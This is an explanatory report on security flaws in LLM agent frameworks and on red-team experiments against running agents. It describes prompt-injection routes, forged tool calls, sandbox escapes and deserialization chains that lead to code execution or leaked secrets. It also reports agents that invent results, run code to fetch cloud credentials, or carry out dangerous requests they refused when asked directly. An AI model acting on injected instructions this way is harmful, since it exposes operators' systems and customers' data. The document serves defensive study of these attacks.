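Flaws that pass model output to a tool were especially hard to fix. Fixes failed for 24 of the 52 such flaws in the sample (roughly 46 percent), compared with 19 of the other 169 (roughly 11 percent).

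LangChain's PALChain answered reasoning and arithmetic questions by running Python code that the model wrote. After researchers reported that an attacker could use it to run system commands (CVE-2023-36258), the developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers got around the block (CVE-2023-44467), the developers extended it, and researchers got around it again. A LangChain developer eventually wrote that approaches based on filtering out dangerous code were "impossible to guarantee". The team moved PALChain to its experimental package.

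An allowlist would have been safer than a growing list of forbidden words, but it would have stopped PALChain from running much of the harmless code that made it useful. The developers of MetaGPT, an agent project for writing software, faced the same problem because MetaGPT has to test the programs it writes by running them, and some legitimate programs delete files. One of its developers responded to a report about code execution by saying that there is "always a tradeoff between security and functionality".

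Developers dealt with 13 flaws by removing the feature. They isolated the risky code in a container or similar environment for only two, though many projects offer containers as an option. Shen and colleagues note that a service with millions of users can hardly start a new container for every session. A container also doesn't suit an agent whose job is to make lasting changes to a database. At the shop, the refund has to reach the real payment provider, so isolating the agent's code wouldn't stop a harmful refund.

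A better-placed check can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Ma and colleagues describe a LlamaIndex flaw (CVE-2024-12911) in which the model could write a database command that created arbitrary files. An AI repair tool tried to fix it by rejecting queries that contained dangerous keywords, but this also rejected harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead had the database block the dangerous operation, while ordinary reads continued to work. Their fix works however the query is worded because, like the 50-dollar check in the shop's payment code, it applies when the action is attempted.

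That example comes from a test of 20 combinations of repair tools and models. On average, they repaired 25.8 percent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the LLM-ecosystem flaws. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41. The official fixes for LLM-in-the-loop flaws were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for LLM-ecosystem flaws.

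The totals in two rows of the results appear to be swapped, since the category counts add up to 11 where the total is 4, and to 4 where the total is 11. The swap wouldn't change the average. The test also replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of querying a live model. This is reasonable for checking a repair, but it can't cover everything a model might write. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2-Codex, so current tools may do better.

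### More disclosures, or more flaws?

All of these LLM studies use records from before most of a much larger rise in CVE records for software of every kind. Lbath, Suri and colleagues counted those records in *SoK*, a November 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They found 89,749 from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

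One likely cause of the rise in vulnerability records is that AI systems are now finding more of the flaws that were already there. Software did not become twice as flawed in a year. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as a finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. These are under 3 percent of the records, but most records name no tool, so the true share could be much higher. The preprint does not establish how much AI contributed to the rise.

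Among the records where Lbath and colleagues could date the vulnerable code, severe bugs at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often by July to October 2026 as in 2025. Bugs that old are not new mistakes, so the increase supports the idea that people are finding more bugs. The researchers could date most records for the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 percent of the rest, so this is weak evidence about young projects such as agent frameworks.

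The increase also depends on who publishes records. Six organisations, including GitHub, Microsoft and Oracle, accounted for two thirds of it. Vendors' and projects' records for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties rose 1.6-fold. Someone comparing two products by their records would therefore need to know whether each maker had begun searching its own code and publishing what it found.

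Many agent frameworks are open-source projects hosted on GitHub, so its CVE records are particularly relevant to them. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, the number of CVE records it published rose by 35 percent in 2025, compared with 21 percent across the whole CVE system. More projects may have chosen to report through GitHub, which would raise its count even if their code had not changed.

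Review capacity also limits what these records show. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports that 1,560 advisories were reviewed in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number, and that this was still not enough to keep up. A search of reviewed advisories could therefore miss a recent framework flaw that is still awaiting review.

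Finding flaws faster doesn't mean that projects fix them faster. Lbath and colleagues found that, across 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For programmes that sent reports to outside maintainers in bulk, 5 to 26 percent of the reports were fixed, compared with 58 to 94 percent for programmes that selected their reports more carefully. The programmes differ in other ways, so selection may not fully explain the gap. But a small framework project that suddenly receives hundreds of AI-generated reports might well end up with a long list of known, unfixed flaws.

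### Why counts do not rank frameworks

A framework with 40 CVE records may have worse code than one with four, but it may also have ten times as many users, pay for vulnerability reports, include many more connections to outside services, or have had a recent thorough audit. The one with four may have had very little attention. Shen and colleagues chose projects by popularity, so even their careful count comes from software that many people had reason to examine.

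Dividing vulnerability counts by lines of code would correct for a framework's size but not for how much effort people put into searching it for flaws. The useful rate would be flaws found per hour of competent searching, but public records don't include the hours spent.

Makers' policies also affect the count. One project may request a CVE for every flaw, while another fixes some quietly or treats a whole category as the user's responsibility. Under LangChain's disclosure rules, an email whose text gets the model to issue a refund isn't in itself a framework flaw, so it wouldn't produce a record. A missing refund limit in the shop's own code wouldn't produce one either, because nobody else installs that code. The attack the shop has most reason to fear could therefore succeed without appearing in any vulnerability database.

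Developers learn more from comparing how frameworks behave than from comparing their CVE counts. For example, Microsoft's framework has a stricter default for checkpoints than LangGraph, and that difference would remain even if both had the same number of CVEs.

Vulnerability records are most useful for checking a particular installation. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* found that 49 percent of the applications it studied depended on libraries with known vulnerabilities, and that about 70 percent of those could reduce the risk by updating. The shop's developer can compare every installed version with the published advisories and update where a fix exists. The developer can also check how the maintainers dealt with earlier flaws. A framework whose maintainers fixed ten flaws in the code that carries out the agent's actions may be a better choice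 than one whose maintainers responded to three flaws only by adding a warning to the documentation.

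## How flaws in framework code arise and how they are found

Code injection and unsafe deserialization are among the most common flaws in public records on LLM software, but those records seldom explain how a flaw got into the code or how it was found. For some patched flaws, the finder or the maintainers have published enough detail to trace an attacker's data from where it entered to where it did harm. In each case below, the framework acted on data without checking where it came from or what it could do.

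### A forged checkpoint in LangGraph

LangGraph's checkpointer can save checkpoints in SQLite, a database that runs inside the application. Each checkpoint has metadata, such as a user's name and a step number, and an application can request the checkpoints whose metadata matches a filter. At the kettle shop, a page of past conversations might request every checkpoint whose user field is "alice".

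A filter has a field name and a value. According to GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), LangGraph safely passed the value to the database as a parameter but inserted the field name directly into the text of the query. Anyone who could choose the field name could therefore add database commands (CVE-2025-67644). At the shop, an attacker could use this to read other customers' conversations.

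It could also let an attacker run commands on the server through a request for old conversations. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes how an attacker could make the database return a row that isn't stored in any table. The attacker puts the row's contents, including a forged checkpoint, into the query, and LangGraph loads the forged checkpoint along with the real ones. The loading code would import any Python module and call any function that the checkpoint named (CVE-2026-28277).

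The chain works only if the team runs LangGraph on its own server with the SQLite checkpointer, offers a way to fetch conversation history, and lets users supply the filter's field names. If the shop's developer writes the field name into the code and takes only the value from the customer, the attack fails. LangChain's hosted service uses a different database and isn't vulnerable.

LangChain released a fix for the database injection on 10 December 2025, 21 days after Check Point's report. It released a fix for unsafe loading on 5 March 2026, 106 days after the report, but this fix blocks nothing unless the developer turns on strict mode. Even in strict mode, LangGraph may skip the list of permitted types, with a warning, if the checkpointer doesn't support the list.

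The maintainers say in their GitHub advisory, *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), that an attacker must be able to write to the checkpoint store. Porat's chain didn't need write access, because the forged row existed only in a query result. By March, updating the SQLite package closed this known route, so the maintainers could reasonably say they knew of no practical way to exploit the loading flaw. That would change if someone found another way to get a forged checkpoint loaded.

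The severity ratings also don't reflect the combined risk, because CVSS scores each flaw separately. GitHub rates the injection as high and the loading flaw as moderate, and the moderate rating assumes an attacker who already has high privileges. A developer who fixed only the flaws rated high would have broken this chain, but the loading flaw could still be used in another.

Porat reported a third flaw (CVE-2026-27022) in the checkpointer for Redis, another kind of database. OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* places it in a JavaScript package and describes a way to bypass access controls, but does not mention running code. Check Point's company summary says the full chain works with either SQLite or Redis. Porat's technical account demonstrates it only for SQLite, so it is safer to claim only that the chain works with SQLite.

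### Plain data that LangChain treated as an object

LangChain's core library has functions that convert objects to data for storage and functions that rebuild the objects from that data. Each saved object contains a reserved key. The loading code builds an object wherever it finds this key and leaves everything else as plain data.

Plain data can contain the same label, by accident or because an attacker put it there. The saving code has to escape such data, which means marking it so that the loading code doesn't treat it as an object. LangChain's saving functions didn't do this (CVE-2025-68664), so when an application saved a customer's data and loaded it back, part of that data could become a live object.

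The data could come from the model, whose replies carry extra fields alongside the text. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) calls those fields the most common route for an attack. A hostile email could get the model to produce the reserved label in one of these fields, and the application might then save and reload the reply as part of an ordinary feature. The advisory lists twelve affected uses, including message history, some caches and an older way of streaming events to the screen.

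By default, the loading functions could also fill in secrets from environment variables, where many servers keep passwords and access keys. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found a class that LangChain allowed the loader to build and that contacted a web address as soon as it was created. The attacker could choose the address and include a secret in the request, so the sender of an email could receive the shop's payment key without seeing a reply from the agent.

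The flaw was limited because the loader would only build objects from approved packages, and most classes in those packages do nothing harmful when instantiated. Cyata suspected that loading alone might be enough to run an attacker's code but didn't find a way to do it. Its attack also needed the application to use a rebuilt prompt template after loading.

LangChain fixed the missing escape and changed three defaults. The loader now accepts a narrower list of classes, doesn't read secrets from the environment, and blocks the kind of template that can run code. LangChain warned that these changes would break some programs. Ten weeks later, the same company decided that LangGraph's checkpoint loader should only log a warning about unfamiliar types, and it's hard to see why. Checkpoints may contain more of the developer's own types, which would make a strict default more disruptive, but LangGraph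 can work out much of the list of types to allow from the program's definitions.

Yarden Porat, who found the flaw and later wrote Check Point's LangGraph account, first looked for places where LangChain did something dangerous with data, then worked backwards to see whether an attacker could get data there. It took him quite a while to find a way to leak secrets, and it worked only if he could control what the loader received. The route to the loader was hard to spot because the mistake was a missing line in the saving code.

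The gap had existed for two and a half years in one of the most closely examined AI frameworks. Cyata says earlier researchers had mostly looked at LangChain's tools and integrations and had published little about its core. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report. The project's highest previous bounty was $125, which may help explain why so few people had spent weeks reading the core code.

### Arguments the model chooses

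Two flaws in Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft library that Agent Framework has since replaced, let the arguments a model writes for its tools do more than they should.

One flaw was in the Python version's in-memory vector store, which holds documents and finds those relevant to a search. The store has a filter for narrowing results, and text that the model supplied for a search could run as code (CVE-2026-26030). A single prompt could start a program on the machine running the agent. According to the blog infosecge, the attack requires an old version of the package, the in-memory store, and the search tool in its default configuration. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists a severity of 9.9 out of 10 and advises anyone who can't update to keep this store out of production.

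The other flaw (CVE-2026-25592) was in the .NET version. Semantic Kernel can run the model's code in an isolated environment, and a helper function copies files from there to the host machine. The programmers had marked this function as one the model could call, and it accepted any destination path. Without breaking the isolation, an attacker could therefore use hostile text to get the model to write a file into a host folder whose contents run at the next sign-in.

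According to infosecge, Microsoft's fix removed the marking, so the model can no longer call the function. The fix also added a check that restricts programs still calling the function to permitted folders. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* adds that file uploads are now off unless a developer enables them. Removing the marking is the stronger measure because an attacker might find a path that gets past the check, but no path helps if the model can't request the copy.

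CrewAI had a related problem with a tool that ran Python code written by the model. The tool was supposed to run the code in a Docker container, but when Docker wasn't available, it switched to a weaker sandbox written in Python, which blocked a list of dangerous modules. The list left out ctypes, which lets Python code call C functions, so code could escape the sandbox (CVE-2026-2275).

CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes this flaw and three others. One concerns the switch itself (CVE-2026-2287). The other two are in a file-loading tool that didn't check which file it was reading (CVE-2026-2285) and in search tools that didn't check which web addresses they contacted (CVE-2026-2286). An attacker could use the last two to read passwords from the server or reach a company's internal services. The code-execution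 attack works only if the developer has enabled code execution or added the tool for it by hand.

CrewAI objected to part of the report, saying that the tool did check for Docker each time it ran code and that its documentation described the weaker fallback. That may be true, but the tool switched to the fallback without warning. A developer who tested the agent with Docker running would have seen the stronger protection and had no reason to suspect that a later Docker crash would remove it. A tool that fails closed would have refused to run without its protection, and somebody would have noticed that it had stopped working.

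CrewAI first planned to add ctypes to the list of blocked modules, but instead removed the tool and both of its environments. It now tells developers to use an external sandbox. As with LangChain's PALChain, a longer blocklist would probably have worked only until someone found another omission. For the file and web flaws, CrewAI wrote two shared checking functions and applied them in more than 20 tools. These are easier to maintain than a separate check in each tool, but a developer can turn them off with one setting.

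### Tool calls that no model made

The program's dispatch code normally runs a tool when the model's reply calls it. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), this code could run a tool without a reply calling it.

The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports research by Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of Stealth. They found that some agent software accepted any data formatted as a tool call without checking that the model had produced it. In Google's ADK, an attacker needed to control the events in a session's record or submit a message that already contained a function call. Google addressed the problem in version 2.5.0.

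Suppose the shop's chat page passes the visitor's whole message structure to the framework, when it should pass only the text. A visitor could then submit a ready-made call to the refund tool. In some of the attacks that Ingber and Ivgi found, the model never ran, so a carefully written system prompt or a model trained to resist injection would not have stopped them. The 50-dollar limit in the payment code would still apply.

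Amazon's AgentCore service had a similar flaw (CVE-2026-18830), although an attacker had to be a logged-in user. Amazon now rejects tool calls from the caller. According to the researchers, AgentCore's harness runs on the open-source library Strands. On 5 August 2026, Strands still skipped the model whenever the latest message contained a tool call. Someone proposed removing this shortcut in April, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted.

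The shortcut is dangerous only in applications where an attacker can submit structured messages or alter the stored history. Resuming a tool call without asking the model again can be legitimate, for example after a pause for human approval. Strands has separate code for that, which uses only a message that the agent itself stored before the pause, whereas the broader shortcut accepts whatever message comes last.

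Development interfaces can give outsiders the access that such an attack requires. If someone exposes one to the internet without a login, a stranger may be able to edit the session record that the framework trusts. northecho-dev's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* reports finding test and internal entry points on public interfaces with no authentication.

### Which versions have the fixes

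| Flaw | Package | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer | 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | LangGraph | 1.0.10, with strict mode switched on |
| CVE-2026-27022 | LangGraph's Redis checkpointer | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain's core library | 1.2.5, or 0.3.81 in the older series |
| CVE-2026-26030 | Semantic Kernel for Python | 1.39.4 |
| CVE-2026-25592 | Semantic Kernel for .NET | 1.71.0 |
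| CVE-2026-2275, -2285, -2286 and -2287 | CrewAI | Releases current on 20 May 2026 |
| Tool calls without a model turn | Google ADK for Python | 2.5.0 |

A developer who checks only one record of a flaw may wrongly conclude that it has not been fixed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) says that no patch for LangGraph's loading flaw is publicly known, but the maintainers' advisory names one. The main text of the CERT Coordination Center's note says that CrewAI has no complete patch, but CrewAI's statement further down the same page says that current releases fix all four flaws. The maintainers' own advisory or statement is the better guide to which version to install, and a security alert based only on the CVE record may omit that information.

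The developer also has to check the right package. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer has its own version number, so updating LangGraph alone doesn't necessarily fix the injection flaw. Cyata similarly advises checking the version of LangChain's core library, which may be installed as part of another package.

### Eleven flaws, and arguments about what counts

On 5 August 2026, Porat and his Check Point colleague Shahar Tal presented a year of this work at Black Hat, a security conference in the United States. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Vaughan, 2026), their talk covered eleven vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK. *The Runtime Is the Bug*, by morphic, gives the same figures, citing the technology news site The Register, and notes that most of the flaws are of types security teams have known for decades.

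The talk's title, "No Tools Required", refers to what an attacker can do once hostile text has reached the model. Prompt injection can do harm even when an agent has no dangerous tools, though people often assume otherwise. LangChain's missing escape, for example, could leak a server's secrets through logging or message history even if the agent had no tools.

The Nexus Podcast introduced the same research as "a dozen" vulnerabilities rather than eleven. The difference may be only rounding, but these totals depend on what people agree to call a vulnerability. Porat also told LangChain about places where LangGraph pasted numbers, such as the maximum number of results, into database queries. Python doesn't enforce the declared type of a value when a program runs, so text could arrive where the code expected a number. LangChain fixed this but said it wasn't a vulnerability, because an attack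 would work only if the application accepted untrusted input without checking it.

LangChain also doubted that the filter flaw gave attackers anything new, arguing that users who can choose arbitrary filter fields probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. But it concedes in the same advisory that applications may rely on filters to keep one user's data from another. In such an application, a customer who is allowed to search her own conversations has no legitimate access to anyone else's. An attacker who also exploits the loading flaw gains control of the server, which is far more than database access.

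Google also initially refused to call its flaw a bug, according to *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* (Callahan, 2026). This account is secondhand and gives little idea of Google's reasoning.

These disputes are usually about whether the framework's maker or the application's developer should have made the missing check. The maker has a good case when the developer's mistake would be obvious to any competent programmer, such as giving strangers a password to the database, and a weaker one when the safe and unsafe uses look alike. LangGraph protected the value in a filter but not the field name, and a developer couldn't tell this from the outside. CrewAI's fallback falls somewhere between these cases, since a careful reader of the documentation could have learned about it.

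A vulnerability is not necessarily being exploited. On 6 March 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of LangGraph's loading flaw. The agency judged that an attack would be hard to automate but would have total technical impact. A team could reasonably treat such a flaw as less urgent than one already under attack and still fix it within the month.

### Tracing data through the code

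Porat found LangChain's flaw by reading code for a long time. Taint analysis automates part of that work. A tool marks data that an attacker may control as tainted, then follows it through the source code. The data enters at a source, such as a web request, and could do harm at a sink, such as a function that runs code or queries a database. If tainted data can get from a source to a sink without an adequate check, the tool reports the path. Most such tools use static analysis, which means they read the code without running it.

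In an ordinary web application, every step in handling a customer's message is visible in the code. One line reads the message, another copies it into a variable, and a third puts it into a query. In an agent, the message goes into a model and a tool call comes out, and the source code doesn't show which words of the message influenced which argument.

The analysis therefore needs a rule for whether model output counts as tainted. Treating all of it as tainted will include every path that an injection could take, along with many that are harmless in practice, while treating it as clean will miss every LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. Treating it as tainted is the sensible choice for security, since no one can guarantee what a model will write after reading hostile text, but it leaves reviewers with more work.

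The next gap in tracing the data comes just after the model's reply. Ordinary code calls a function by name, so an analyzer can identify which function runs. An agent takes the tool's name from the model's reply and looks up the function while the program is running, so the analyzer can follow the data only if it accounts for how each framework registers its tools. Semantic Kernel's file-copying function carried a marking that made it available to the model, so a search for marked functions that write files would have found it quickly.

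*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024) presented an early tool of this kind, LLMSmith. It works backwards, much as Porat did, from functions that execute code to the framework functions that a developer would call. The researchers then tried prompts on applications built with those frameworks to see whether the dangerous code was reachable in practice. This testing is important because a chain of function calls is weaker evidence than traced data, since one function can call another without passing it anything the attacker controls.

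The patched LangGraph injection is a textbook case of text pasted into a query. To find it by tracing, a tool would have had to assume that an attacker controls the filter's field name, because a library on its own contains no web page or customer to supply untrusted input. If the tool assumed the same about every value a developer can pass to every function, it would also report functions whose purpose is to run the developer's own queries.

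LangChain's flaw is harder for an analysis tool to find because the dangerous data passes through storage. One part of the program saves the data and another loads it, possibly much later and in a different process. The tool has to connect the two and recognise that the saving code should have escaped a particular label. That requirement came from LangChain's own format, so a general-purpose tool wouldn't check for it.

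The usual method would not find the forged tool calls in ADK, because dispatch code is supposed to run tools on request and the data follows the same path whether the request is genuine or forged. To find the flaw, someone has to write down the rule that only a reply from the model may start a tool call, then check the code against it.

False alarms limit how useful these tools are. If a scan of a framework reports 100 paths, of which ten are real flaws, and each takes half an hour to check, the review takes 50 hours, or five hours per real flaw. A company with a security team might accept that, but a volunteer who maintains a framework in the evenings would probably stop reading after the first dozen false alarms.

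### Testing with generated inputs

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for behavior that should never occur. For a conventional program, the inputs may be almost random bytes, and a crash is the usual sign of a flaw.

To test an agent, the input has to be a sentence that leads the model to call a particular tool with a particular kind of argument. Random bytes are useless because the model will reply that it doesn't understand. The tester also needs a way to recognize a successful attack, since an agent may keep responding normally after running an attacker's code. One solution is to put a harmless marker in the input and check whether it reaches a dangerous function in a form that would let an attacker take control.

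AgentFuzz, the tool in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), first traces routes through the code to dangerous functions, then has a language model write prompts that seem likely to trigger the tools along those routes. After each run, it measures how close the agent came to the dangerous function and uses the more promising prompts to write new ones. Some changes are meant to get the agent to choose the right tool, and others to get the right argument through the checks along the route.

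A successful run is better evidence than a traced path because it shows that a real model produced the necessary output and that no check stopped it. The result can still be a false alarm if the tester misjudges what the marker's arrival means, or if the agent was running in a container where the code could do no harm.

An unsuccessful run is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model chooses the vulnerable tool only once in 20 attempts, a tester needs about 45 attempts with the same prompt to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it happen. Each attempt may involve several paid model calls. The result can also change when the developer switches models, even though the flaw in the framework's code is the same.

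Testers can avoid some of this by removing the model. They write the replies that a manipulated model might give and pass them directly to the framework, as Ma and colleagues did when they tested repairs. These tests are fast and repeatable, and they examine exactly the code that a framework's maintainers can fix. They don't show how hard it would be to make a real model give those replies. That hardly matters to maintainers, since the code ought to be safe whatever the model writes, but it does matter to a shop deciding whether to shut down its agent immediately.

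Fuzzing also finds only flaws that can occur under the test conditions. CrewAI's unsafe fallback appeared only when Docker was unavailable, so fuzzing with Docker running would never have reached it, however many inputs were tried. A tester would have to think of stopping Docker, which takes the same kind of suspicion as finding the flaw by hand.

### When a search finds nothing

An audit that reproduces an attack shows that a flaw exists in a particular version under particular conditions. Other people can check the result without having to estimate how thorough the auditor was. Researchers other than Porat independently found LangGraph's injection and loading flaws in November and December 2025, so there is little doubt that both were real.

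A clean audit result depends on what the auditor looked for. In the audit of nine frameworks mentioned above, northecho-dev filed 18 reports and found nothing wrong with CrewAI, but the CERT Coordination Center's note lists four flaws in it, including one that let an attacker run code. Perhaps the auditor examined a later version, after the fixes. Still, someone choosing a framework from the audit results could easily have assumed that CrewAI was safe.

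LangChain's missing escape is a stronger example because researchers missed it for two and a half years, even though many of them had found other flaws in the same project. They had been searching the parts where earlier flaws had turned up. More searching of that kind would have made LangChain's tools safer but would not have improved the core library.

A clean scan can still be informative if its report lists which version the tool examined, which data it treated as hostile, which functions it counted as dangerous and whether it followed data through the model and through storage. Readers could then see, for example, that the scan didn't cover forged tool calls. Running the same tool on old versions with known flaws would also help. If it misses CVE-2025-68664 in a copy of LangChain from November 2025, a clean scan of a new release is little evidence that the release is free of similar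 flaws. Finding that flaw would be some evidence that the tool works, though weaker if its makers used the flaw to design it.

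## Experiments that attack running agents

A code audit can show that a hostile email could reach a dangerous function, but not how often a real model would pass the email's text along. To measure that, researchers build a working agent, attack it and count how many attacks succeed. The kettle shop's developer might want to know whether the choice of framework changes the success rate when the model, task and attacks stay the same.

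### Five models in AutoGen and CrewAI

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, tested the security of running agents more directly than earlier studies. They built a university information service twice, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. Each version had seven agents, including an orchestrator that routed requests to specialists for topics such as finances and course registration. The agents could query a database of invented student records, search the web and run Python code in a container.

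The two versions delegated work differently. In AutoGen, an agent handed the whole conversation to a specialist, which then took over. In CrewAI, the orchestrator stayed in charge, assigned subtasks and combined the answers.

Nguyen and Husain ran 13 attacks on each version with each of five models, for 130 cases in total. In seven of the attacks, they asked the agents to reveal their fellow agents, instructions or tools. In the others, they tried to reach internal network addresses, find secrets in files, insert database commands or look up a student's record. The table shows how many of the 13 attacks succeeded.

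| Model | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 |
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 |
| All five | 31 of 65 (47.7%) | 45 of 65 (69.2%) |

The models hardly differed when results from both frameworks were combined. Of 26 attacks on each model, 14 succeeded against Nova Pro, the fewest, and 16 each against Claude and Grok, the most. The frameworks differed more, by 21.5 percentage points.

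A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If all 130 results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.477 × 0.523/65 + 0.692 × 0.308/65), or about 0.084. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the observed difference gives a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 38 points.

That calculation ignores the pairing in the data, since each combination of model and attack was tested once in each framework. Both frameworks gave the same result in 51 of the 65 pairs. In the other 14, the attack worked only on CrewAI. If a coin toss decided each disagreement, all 14 would favor the same framework about once in 8,000 tries. An interval that uses the pairing runs from about 12 to 32 points.

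Six of the 14 disagreements came from Grok 2, and without it the gap shrinks to 15 points. For a developer planning to use a sixth model, the relevant sample is the five models rather than the 65 pairs, which widens the interval to about 1 to 42 points. So luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap for another model is very uncertain.

### What else changed with the framework

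Nguyen and Husain say they ran the same prompts everywhere, but their appendix gives different wording for 11 of the 13 attacks. Some differences were hard to avoid, because CrewAI delegates a task where AutoGen transfers it. Others matter more. One attack asked CrewAI's orchestrator to list its own tools but asked AutoGen's orchestrator to get the list from a specialist. Another searched different folders in the two versions.

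Only two attacks used identical prompts on both frameworks. They succeeded in seven of ten cases on CrewAI and five of ten on AutoGen, and both of CrewAI's extra successes were with Nova Pro. In the other 12 cases where the frameworks' results differed, the wording of the attack differed too. One of the two identical prompts was a plain request for a student's details, which Nguyen and Husain call a baseline authorization test, so it's not clear that answering it was a security failure.

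Each case ran only once, so an attack that works half the time could have been recorded as either a success or a failure. Repeating all 130 cases ten times would have shown which of the 14 disagreements were stable.

Another problem is that the scoring measures refusal rather than security. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry it out, even if something outside the agent blocked it. They say the database tools used parameterized queries, which should make inserted database commands harmless, but an agent could fail the test just by passing the commands on. Grok 2 on CrewAI sometimes invented results, including the contents of a web page that didn't exist and a secret that decoded to "Hello world!". The results matrix marks both attacks as successes, although no real data leaked.

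In another case, Grok 2 wrote and ran code to fetch cloud credentials. The code failed only because the test machine wasn't in Google's cloud. It makes sense to count this as a successful attack, since the same agent could have leaked the credentials on a different server.

Refusals can also make an agent look safer than it is, so it is more useful to measure what the agent does. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) compared what coding agents refused with what they actually did, using records of tool calls and changes inside a sandbox. Agents that refused a dangerous request when it was made directly could still carry it out as part of an ordinary-looking job. Some attacks failed only because the agent wasn't capable enough to finish them, so a better model might have made the agent less safe.

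Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because each handoff gives the model a chance to reconsider and because the specialist sees the whole conversation. Both ideas are plausible, but Nguyen and Husain didn't test whether the gap narrows when CrewAI's specialists also see the full conversation. They also describe earlier work in which Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the same instructions, model and tools in both frameworks and concluded that most of the risks didn't depend on the framework.

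The experiment is also out of date. It used 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and AutoGen is now in maintenance mode. Choosing AutoGen today because of these numbers would be a mistake.

### Later comparisons

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. All four used the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, in twelve experiments.

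The four frameworks had mostly the same results. All four let an agent read a secret file when hostile instructions asked it to combine several permitted tools. All four read a private file when someone swapped it in after the permission check and before the read. None followed a crafted path out of its folder, because the researchers had added path checks or a sandbox.

In two experiments on communication between agents, Lazer and colleagues built two versions in every framework, one unprotected and one that checked who had authorized the request. The attacks worked on all four unprotected versions and on none of the protected ones, regardless of framework. The researchers wrote some of the checks themselves, so the results show what protection a developer can build, not what each framework supplies.

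Where the frameworks differed, none was clearly the most secure. One style of injection led agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw to open a secret file, but not the agent in AutoGen. But AutoGen did worst when the researchers planted false claims in the conversation history, repeating them in 92.8 percent of cases, compared with 66.9 percent for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's lower rate counts for less because it also answered only 61.3 percent of ordinary questions correctly, while the others managed 87 to 91 percent. Lazer and colleagues decline to rank the frameworks, which seems right.

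Attacks on a stronger model had similar results. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put hostile text into files, emails and web pages that an agent would encounter during a long working session. They ran each of the benchmark's 120 cases three times and took the majority result. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0 percent of cases on OpenClaw, 45.8 percent on NemoClaw and 48.6 percent on Nanobot.

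Wei and colleagues tested too few cases to establish their conclusion that the framework changes how safe an agent is. With 120 cases per framework, an unpaired interval for the gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot runs from about −4 to 21 percentage points, which includes zero. Changing the model had a much clearer effect. On OpenClaw, the success rate ranged from 40 percent with Sonnet 4.6 to 75 percent with GPT-5.1.

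NemoClaw had a slightly higher rate than OpenClaw, even though it is a version of OpenClaw with a sandbox and limits on network access. Wei and colleagues counted actions such as putting a false value into a draft email, and a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from doing that in a folder where it is supposed to write emails.

Other studies provide weaker evidence about frameworks. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that most weaknesses don't depend on the framework, but it gave each framework a different task. Its CrewAI agent answered a restaurant's phone and its AutoGen agent gave advice on shares, so the test can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the task. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, attacked AutoGen and CrewAI with 300 hostile cases and found both highly vulnerable. However, some of their attackers could add tools or rewrite an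 agent's instructions, which requires far more access than an outsider who can only send email would have.

Research outside security also suggests that the model usually matters more than the framework. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents with the same model but different frameworks agreed on 85 to 93 percent of tasks, while agents with the same framework but different models agreed on 47 to 88 percent.

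*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 tests of traits such as bias and flattery. The software around the model explained 0.5 percent of the variation in results, but one design lowered scores by 7.3 points, largely because it split up multiple-choice questions and lost the answer options. A framework can therefore seem to make a model less safe when it has in fact changed the question. Nguyen and Husain's result is open to the same doubt because their prompts differed.

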